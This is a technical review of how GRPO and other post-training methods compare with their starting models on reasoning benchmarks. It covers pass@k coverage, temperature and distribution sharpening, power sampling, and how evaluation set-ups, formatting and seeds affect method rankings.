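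The output limit can also work against GRPO. Training with a long limit often produces a model that writes longer answers, which a shorter limit in the test cuts off. Yang therefore recommends testing a model at or above the limit used in its training.

Reliability rose in all 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers. Grading explains part of this increase. In a sample of 40 problems on which the trained model did better, 12 of the compared answers differed only in form or in how the checker had graded them.

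Yang re-scored eight of the pairs at the temperatures their developers had used, and the balance between finishing and reliability stayed much the same. One result changed: Polaris-1.7B showed no gain at T = 0.6, but at its developers' setting of 1.4 it beat its starting model, still at 0.6, by 1.9 points. This fits the hypothesis that a GRPO checkpoint does best near its training temperature, which was about 1.5 for Polaris-1.7B. The evidence is weak, though, because the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.7 points.

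Even when GRPO clearly improved scores, problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's test sets. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepScaleR. Its lead over R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at pass@1 to 0.2 at pass@10, which would be expected if GRPO mainly made the starting model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

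## Does GRPO do more than lower the effective temperature?

If GRPO mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, sampling from the starting model at a lower temperature may give some of the same benefit without training. GRPO would then be a form of sharpening, which means moving probability towards responses that were already likely under the starting model. Comparing a GRPO checkpoint with its starting model at a single temperature would partly measure how sharp their output distributions are.

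The starting model's sampling temperature can greatly change GRPO's measured gain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 78.5% after GRPO. GRPO's gain is therefore 28.9 points over ordinary sampling and 9.5 points over low-temperature sampling.

A lower effective temperature can't explain everything GRPO does. Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability, so if GRPO only lowered the effective temperature, greedy decoding would give the same responses before and after training. Researchers disagree about what else GRPO does, partly because some measure pass@1 and others measure pass@k.

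### Pass@k before and after training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared released GRPO models with their starting models, drawing k responses per problem, with k up to 1,024. Both sets of models used T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and the same prompt without worked examples. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

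A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But a 2% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The GRPO model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The starting model also solved all but one of those 20.

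More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge for the starting model, and to four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses don't seem to help the starting model more than the trained one, though these numbers are very small.

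They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and saved checkpoints during training. The scores below are for olympiad problems from Omni-MATH that were left out of training.

| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
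| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Continued training therefore caused most of the loss in coverage (the share of problems a model can solve at least once). PPO, trained in the same set-up, reached 26.8% pass@1 and 69.2% pass@256 on Omni-MATH, so the pattern isn't specific to GRPO.

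Much of the early gain on MATH-500 probably comes from better formatting. The starting model scored only 34.5% here, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Pass@256 is less sensitive to formatting errors, because one well-formatted correct answer in 256 is enough.

### Raising the trained model's temperature

Yue and colleagues found that the starting model got worse above T = 1, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model's scores stayed fairly level. Testing both models above T = 1 will therefore show a larger gain from GRPO than testing them at 0.6. The researchers chose 0.6 because both models did well there.

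If the trained model loses coverage only because its output distribution is sharper, a higher temperature should restore the coverage. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its average entropy roughly matched that of the starting model at T = 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47.

The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still covered more problems. Lower entropy thus explains some of the lost coverage and leaves the rest unexplained. One possible reason is that average entropy doesn't show where a model is uncertain. A model may vary its wording a lot and its method very little, and a higher temperature won't easily bring back a method that training has almost eliminated. (Whether entropy matching is a good general rule is a question for the section on fair settings.)

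A newer experiment also found that changing the temperature did not recover coverage. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. The starting model scored 61.6% at T = 0.6, so here the trained model lost its lead at small k by k = 256 but did not fall clearly behind.

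Both tests check whether raising the trained model's sampling temperature restores its pass@k. The opposite test is to sharpen the starting model's output distribution and check whether its pass@1 reaches GRPO's, but there is more than one way to sharpen a distribution.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, which can make the most likely complete response less likely. Suppose a model starts its response with token a 40% of the time and token b 60% of the time. Token a leads to a single response, while token b leads to three equally likely ones, each with a 20% probability overall. The most likely complete response starts with a, but lowering the temperature makes the model choose a less often.

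At T = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities of the two first tokens and rescales them, so the probability of *a* becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. If it squared and rescaled the probabilities of the four complete responses instead, the probability of *a* would be 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%.

| Method | Response starting with a | Each response starting with b |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 40% | 20% |
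| T = 0.5 at each token | 31% | 23% |
| Squaring whole-response probabilities | 57% | 14% |

The two methods move a's probability in opposite directions, and the gap widens as the sharpening gets stronger. Greedy decoding never chooses a, because it picks the first token using b's total of 60%, without accounting for the later three-way split. Raising whole-response probabilities to a very high power makes a almost certain. In a reasoning problem, b could be a common opening that leads to many mediocre attempts, and a could be a rarer one that leads to a solution the model is confident in.

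Unlike GRPO, neither method uses information about which responses are correct. If sharpening the distribution over whole responses still matches GRPO, then GRPO training mainly raised the probability of responses that were already likely.

### Does power sampling match GRPO's pass@1?

Karan and Du call their method power sampling. Its target is the starting model's distribution with every whole-response probability raised to a power α, which they set to 4. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly, because it requires a sum over all possible responses, so they approximate it by repeated revision:

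1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the starting model, with a correction for how easily the rewriting step produces each.
4. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block.

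The results below are single-answer scores. Karan and Du used only mathematics problems for GRPO training, so HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, tests a skill outside that training.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
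| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. The Phi results are weaker evidence about sharpening, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO on MATH-500, where its pass@k was higher at every k above 1 and matched the starting model's at large k.

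Power sampling is slow, however, generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. With the same block size, this multiple grows in proportion to response length, so it would be roughly 88 for responses ten times as long. Power sampling needs this extra compute for every answer, whereas GRPO uses most of its extra compute during training.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from power sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling therefore recovered 18% of GRPO's gain, compared with 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Karan and Du's paper. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at T = 0.6, while Karan and Du measured them relative to ordinary sampling. Using Karan and Du's low-temperature score as the baseline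 lowers their figure from 87% to 61%. The models and the GRPO training also differ, which may explain the rest.

On the harder AIME problems, power sampling recovered almost none of GRPO's gain. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 10% of the 120 problems with sampling at T = 0.6, 11.7% with greedy decoding and 10.9% with power sampling. Its GRPO version solved 19.3%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%.

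These failures may come partly from the sampler rather than from sharpening. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found a flaw in the original implementation. Each revision runs only to the response's current length, so it can shorten the response but never lengthen it again. They removed that limit and ran several chains of revisions in parallel at different strengths of sharpening, with swaps between chains. Their version beat models trained with reinforcement learning in nearly all of their mathematics, science and programming tests.

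Results from Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, also suggest a problem with the sampler. With α = 1, power sampling shouldn't sharpen anything and should score the same as the starting model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored 22.4% instead of 29.5% on AIME 2024, and 16.0% instead of 27.6% on AIME 2025. At α = 4 it still scored below the starting model, so they concluded that this kind of sharpening fails on hard problems. But it scored 5 and 8 points higher at α = 4 than at α = 1, so sharpening did help, though not enough to make up for the accuracy lost to the sampler.

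### Rewarding likelihood instead of correctness

Mittal and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on a power sampler. They trained the same models twice with RLOO, changing only the reward. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. One version rewarded correct answers. The other rewarded responses for being likely under the starting model, which is sharpening by training. They tested with sampling at T = 1.

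Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Training reward | Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
| Likelihood | Best | 35.4 / 60.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 13.6 / 30.0 |
| Likelihood | Last | 12.0 / 23.3 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 4.9 / 10.0 |
| Correctness | Best | 43.4 / 64.4 | 29.0 / 48.9 | 16.6 / 26.7 |
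| Correctness | Last | 40.9 / 66.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |

Training that rewarded likelihood helped at first and then ruined the model, while training that rewarded correctness stayed stable. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to response length. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so the most likely responses tend to be very short. A 10-token response with a probability of 0.5 at each token has a total probability of about 1 in 1,000. For a 500-token solution with 0.95 at each token, the total is less than 1 in 100 billion. With training on responses of fixed length, the last checkpoint of a smaller Qwen model scored 60.0% on MATH-500, compared with 19.6% when length could vary.

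This is good evidence that GRPO-style training doesn't simply aim for the most likely response, but weaker evidence about how much sharpening can achieve. At the best checkpoints, rewarding likelihood produced about half the total pass@1 gain of rewarding correctness, and a higher pass@16 on two of the three tests. On the easier MATH-500, beam search, a decoding method that looks for a highly likely response, scored 69.2% with the smaller Qwen model, against 66.9% after training on correctness. However, stopping the likelihood training at the right moment requires measuring accuracy, so this version of sharpening used some information about correct answers.

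Rewarding correctness also raised pass@16 on all three competitions. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose starting models usually scored higher than the trained models only at much larger k.

The two papers do conflict on the KL penalty. Mittal and colleagues found that a very small penalty improved both pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2024 and 2025. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The second result is also some evidence against the idea, described in the section on reversals, that the penalty preserves variety.

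### The tokens that GRPO changes

The most direct evidence that GRPO does more than lower the temperature comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used two models to generate a single response. At each step, they gave the text so far to both the starting model and its GRPO version. If the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the GRPO model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the starting model at T = 0.6.

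The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but using the GRPO model's choice at those positions raised pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of GRPO's gain. If GRPO had only changed the temperature, the models would never have disagreed, apart from rounding errors.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
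| Same, with its own most likely token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| GRPO model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| GRPO model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The third row is a control, because it is like lowering the temperature to zero only at the positions where the models disagree. This added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, while using the GRPO model's tokens added 5.2, so choosing different tokens mattered more than choosing with greater certainty.

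About a third of GRPO's gain came from the opening word. The GRPO model almost always begins with "Alright", while the model before GRPO training often began with "Assistant", apparently continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem. Some of that third may therefore come from correcting the format.

One problem asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. The starting model failed it all 16 times. It could find two families of solutions but never checked whether they overlapped. In a response that the starting model and the GRPO model wrote jointly, the starting model's most likely next token after the sum 51 + 67 = 118 would have begun a new section. The GRPO model supplied "Wait" instead. The starting model then wrote most of the check, found one solution in both families and gave the correct answer, 117.

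Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, because the rule inserts the word whether or not a check is needed. The GRPO model had learned something about when to write "Wait", even though the starting model could do much of the reasoning that followed.

At k = 256, the joint method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the GRPO model and 61.6% for the starting model. The 95% interval for its lead over the GRPO model is 0.8 to 11.0 points, and the interval for its lead over the starting model just includes zero. If the lead is real, it is possible to keep most of GRPO's pass@1 gain and still have good coverage. The joint method runs both models at every token, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

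### Pooling samples from several temperatures

Pass@k at one temperature may understate what a model can solve. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled from Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 responses per problem at each temperature above zero. Averaged over four model sizes and five benchmarks, the share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher with the responses from all temperatures pooled than with those at T = 0.6 alone.

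Pooling temperatures gives the model about twelve times as many attempts, which would be expected to solve more problems even at a single temperature. To check for this, the researchers drew 13,312 responses from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025. After they discarded correct answers with invalid reasoning, the extra responses solved no new problems, while pooling temperatures solved two more of the 30. Luck could still play a part. One problem that the model solved at T = 0.7 but not at T = 0.9 had only two correct responses in 1,024. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be about a 14% chance of the model failing all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9.

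They then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning and run at its recommended temperature of 1.4. Qwen3-4B did worse at any single temperature, with the widest gap at pass@1. When the researchers pooled its responses from T = 0 to T = 1.4, it matched Polaris-4B. Each model left three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems unsolved, and two of those were the same for both.

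This result is about pass@k and doesn't make Qwen3-4B as good as Polaris-4B for someone who wants one answer. The comparison also pools samples across temperatures only for Qwen3-4B. Polaris-4B might solve more problems with the same range of temperatures, and we would need to test that to tell whether its training added or removed any solutions.

### Coverage on agentic tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a starting model has seen many solutions in pretraining. Agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools, might depend more on skills learned in post-training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of open models, each a starting model and its post-trained version, on three agentic benchmarks. The post-trained models usually led at pass@1, but the starting models usually led by pass@128.

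Large models showed the largest gaps. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of tasks that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model solved every time rose from zero to 26% after post-training, but the share it never solved rose from 12% to 44%.

To summarise such changes, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

S(K) = average over k = 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

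The "sharpening tax" is the starting model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 cases. But the tax can be positive even when the post-trained model hasn't lost coverage. Suppose a second attempt raises the share of tasks solved from 20% to 36% for the starting model and from 80% to 82% for the post-trained model. S(2) is then 0.2 for the starting model and 0.1 for the post-trained model, so the tax is positive even though the post-trained model solves more than twice as many tasks. The pass@128 scores are therefore better evidence of lost solutions.

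The comparison also depends on the set-up. The starting models ran with a simple system prompt and a program that accepted loosely formatted tool commands. On one benchmark, this help raised the average pass@32 of eight starting models from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models ran without it because it lowered their scores, and giving each model the set-up that suits it is reasonable. The lost coverage can't be attributed to GRPO, though, because the developers used a mixture of methods, much of it undisclosed.

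Oh and colleagues isolated reinforcement learning in a smaller experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzle games. They also tried a variant that sets the training temperature separately for each prompt, higher for prompts the model keeps failing and lower for those it solves reliably. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@128, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
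| Starting model | 20.7 / 76.6 | 26.3 / 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 / 55.0 | 63.7 / 74.1 |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1 / 69.7 | 65.0 / 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 / 55.3 | 63.4 / 77.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1 / 72.5 | 67.3 / 81.2 |

PPO and GRPO both raised pass@1 and lowered pass@128 by 11 to 22 points. The rows aren't a fair comparison of PPO and GRPO, because the researchers used the final PPO checkpoint but the best GRPO one. Raising the temperature at test time improved coverage in the larger study but lowered pass@1. Adapting the temperature during training improved both, and recovered 17 of the 21 points of coverage that GRPO had lost on Sokoban.

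## How do the methods rank when training is controlled too?

Using the same decoding settings makes a comparison of two checkpoints fair, but a fair comparison of the methods that produced them also requires comparable training. The studies that come closest to this still disagree about how SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO rank.

### What has to match before decoding matters

Two training runs should share a starting checkpoint, prompts, a source of feedback and a compute budget, and should get a similar amount of tuning, because any one of these can change which method wins. In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved that DPO can reach solutions PPO can't, and their experiments show the effect of two of these factors.

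The starting checkpoint mattered much more for DPO than for PPO when Llama-2-7B was trained to answer safely. DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% starting from an SFT model trained on general instructions, and 71.8% starting from one also trained on safe responses from the preference dataset. PPO reached at least 99.5% from either checkpoint.

PPO's performance depended heavily on tuning. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, adding three refinements to basic PPO one at a time. The scores are pass@5 on the introductory problems.

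| Training | Pass@5 |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

A team that tested only the basic version of PPO would have found it 20 points below SFT instead of 6 points above. PPO's lead also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, fully tuned PPO scored 29.4% and SFT 30.0%.

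Researchers can't make training equal in every respect, because even with the same prompts, the methods learn from different responses: SFT from demonstrations, DPO from preference pairs, and PPO and GRPO from the model's own samples. If every method gets the same number of responses, PPO and GRPO use more compute because they have to generate theirs during training. Matching compute instead gives SFT many more passes over its data.

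One compromise is to sample a single pool of responses from the starting model, then train SFT on the correct ones and DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. But then SFT can't learn from a better teacher, which is often the reason for using it, and DPO's pairs go out of date as the model changes. What the comparison measures therefore depends on which parts of training are held equal.

Xu and colleagues' results on CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, show that the source of the training responses can matter a lot. PPO wrote new programs throughout training and learned from test results, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. With 1,000 samples and ten submissions per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2% and DPO none. The DPO model had started to write meaningless code, so its score is evidence of a failed training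 run rather than a useful estimate of what DPO can do. The gap was modest on the HH dialogues, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) compared the same two methods. PPO came out slightly ahead on several benchmarks, according to a summary in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025). That paper's own comparison put PPO well behind.

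### An equal tuning budget for seventeen algorithms

Spangher and colleagues carried out more than 3,500 training runs with seventeen algorithms. For each task, every algorithm started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and was tuned over 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of one setting specific to the algorithm.

The tasks were Reddit summaries and the HH dialogues. A 2-billion-parameter reward model supplied the reward for both. For summaries, the researchers also tried a rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. They then compared the models trained on the reward model with the SFT starting point on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates over SFT, judged by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model:

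| Method | Reddit summaries | HH dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement-learning method, IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several responses it samples. Spangher and colleagues put all five methods above PPO in their top group. IPO and best-of-N cloning seem to belong there only for summaries, since neither beats PPO on dialogues.

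With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the difference between GRPO and DPO could be due to chance. PPO trails both by 9 to 17 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The judge was also only about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, they would pull every win rate towards 50% and make the real gaps look smaller.

The tuning may still partly explain PPO's low rank. The algorithm-specific setting tuned for PPO was the decoding temperature (1, 1.5 or 2), while for GRPO it was the group size. The shared grid left out batch size and advantage normalisation, the two refinements that improved PPO's poor results in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Twenty-seven runs may also be too few to tune a method with many important settings, even if they are enough for one with few.

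This study also departed from the standard DPO recipe by collecting new preferences during training. That removed the main practical difference between DPO and GRPO, and their final results were close.

### A ranking that reverses with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, standardised the training further. Li's software, OXRL, uses the same code to load models, handle data and score answers for every algorithm. Li trained only Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and scored them with greedy decoding. The rankings may therefore not carry over to sampling, for the reasons given in the section on reversals.

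| Checkpoint | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO is a version of DPO that removes the reference model and adjusts for response length. It ranks last among these methods at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, while SFT falls from second place to last place. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict rankings for larger ones.

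That conclusion doesn't cover PPO or GRPO. Li's results include no PPO models, and the GRPO variants stop at 1.5 billion parameters because they needed two GPUs per run. At that size, the best GRPO variant beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. Its three runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, all above SFT's best run of 55.2%. This variant also used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. Two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% from the same starting model, so GRPO's rank depends heavily on which variant is tested.

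The uniform settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. SFT trained on the dataset's own solutions, while DPO trained on pairs that the model had generated. Every method also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, even at 7 billion parameters, where Li switched to LoRA, which needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added weights. Researchers usually give LoRA a higher learning rate than full training, so SFT may have gained only 0.6 points at that size because it learned too slowly.

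To rule out LoRA as the cause of the reversal, Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference. SimPO scored 6.90% both ways, and SFT's original full-training run scored 18.04%, the same as its LoRA run. These exact matches could be coincidence, but they are suspicious and make the check less reassuring.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The five methods tied, with scores between 26.5% and 27.0% and a margin of error of about 1.2 points on each score from 5,000 problems. The GRPO variant's fall from first to fourth and SimPO's rise from last to second therefore don't show that the ranking changed.

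### Strict and flexible answer matching

The 3-billion-parameter starting model's score of 10.7% is far too low to reflect its ability, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2%. The score is low because strict matching counts an answer only if it follows a fixed marker. Flexible matching accepts the last number in the response and raises the larger model's score to 62.9%.

Li gives both scores for the original training runs, before some later reruns changed a few strict scores slightly.

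| Size | Checkpoint | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| 1.5B | SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| 3B | Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, whether training improves the model's score depends on the scoring rule. SFT scores about 7 points above the starting model under strict matching but almost 19 points below it under flexible matching.

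At 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first under flexible matching. SimPO falls to fourth of five, behind DPO and two of its variants, IPO and KTO, so its rise to first place depends on formatting. The reversal between SFT and DPO is less sensitive to formatting. Under flexible matching, SFT still scores 5.8 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.7 points lower at 7 billion.

Flexible matching can also lower a score. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower under it than under the other rule, so on at least 4.9% of problems the model gave the right answer after the marker and then wrote another number. Reading a sample of the responses on which the two rules disagree would show which score to trust.

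Li also varied the prompts by model size, giving the smallest models no worked examples and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models eight. Examples show a model what format to use, so prompts and formatting could both have contributed to the differences between sizes.

### Repeated runs and an overstated null result

Li found that a bug had made many of the repeated runs identical. The software never passed the random seed to the component that orders the training data, so SFT, DPO and related methods trained on the same data in the same order every time. The 1.5-billion-parameter DPO model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

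After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order stayed the same. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li reports no such reruns at 7 billion parameters, so the evidence for the half of the reversal in which DPO and SimPO overtake SFT comes from effectively one training run per method.

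Li also found that none of 19 DPO variants significantly beat ordinary DPO. Li ran each algorithm five times at 1.5 billion parameters. Because making 19 comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026.

Li's claim that this design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, or about one point, can't be right. With five runs per method and such a strict threshold, a standard power calculation gives only about a 2% chance. An 80% chance would require a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a variant would need to be almost 8 points better.

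ORPO was the most successful variant, beating DPO by 4.1 points (p = 0.013). Even if its true advantage were that large, a repeat of the test would fail to detect it more than half the time. Li's results are therefore compatible with several variants being a few points better than DPO. They do support the finding that SimPO was worse at this size, since it trailed by 11.5 points.

The bug also raises a question about the reported standard deviations. Li says 12 of the 20 algorithms had identical final losses across all five seeds, but the results give every algorithm a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical checkpoints should score almost the same under greedy decoding, and Li doesn't explain where the variation came from.

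### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses from the model, keeps the correct ones and uses them for SFT. This narrower comparison can control more, because both methods can use the same prompts, starting model and answer checker, with no outside teacher.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA. Each problem gave a range of whole numbers and a series of operations, such as keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and reporting the median. There were 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a subset of 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the starting model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. At the start of training, only those 73 prompts would give GRPO the mix of right and wrong responses it needs.

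Chaudhry fixed the hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before training began, and trained three seeds per condition. Fine-tuning had a 27-run search for its best settings, while GRPO used a single published recipe. These are the scores on 300 test problems with greedy decoding, where the starting model scored 67.3%:

| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on correct answers | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
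|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO's 10.9-point lead over fine-tuning comes from a comparison that Chaudhry planned in advance. GRPO led in all three pairs of seeds, by 10.3 to 12.0 points, and the 95% interval for the lead is 6.7 to 15.1 points. Both methods used the same prompts, but GRPO had 19,200 sampled responses and fine-tuning had 14,016. On the easy and mixed prompts, both had 19,200 and GRPO still led, although Chaudhry added those comparisons after seeing the test results.

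With the sampled responses matched, the amount of training still differed. On the easy prompts, fine-tuning trained on 47 million tokens in 6,920 steps and GRPO on 12 million tokens in 300 steps. GRPO also wrote longer answers and hit the output limit more often, which counted against it. Even if every cut-off response from fine-tuning counted as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points.

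Fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that choosing the right prompts would give it most of GRPO's advantage. Sampling new responses from the model as it improved helped more. Three rounds of this recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, though rerunning the same checkpoint on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

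The decoding temperature changes some of these results. Chaudhry also averaged accuracy over eight responses per problem at T = 1, and trained a control model with GRPO, rewarding it for stating a final answer, right or wrong. The ranges below cover the three sets of prompts.

| Checkpoint | Greedy | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 65.9–69.6 | 51.2–54.4 |
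| GRPO, reward for correctness | 74.3–78.8 | 70.1–77.1 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 |

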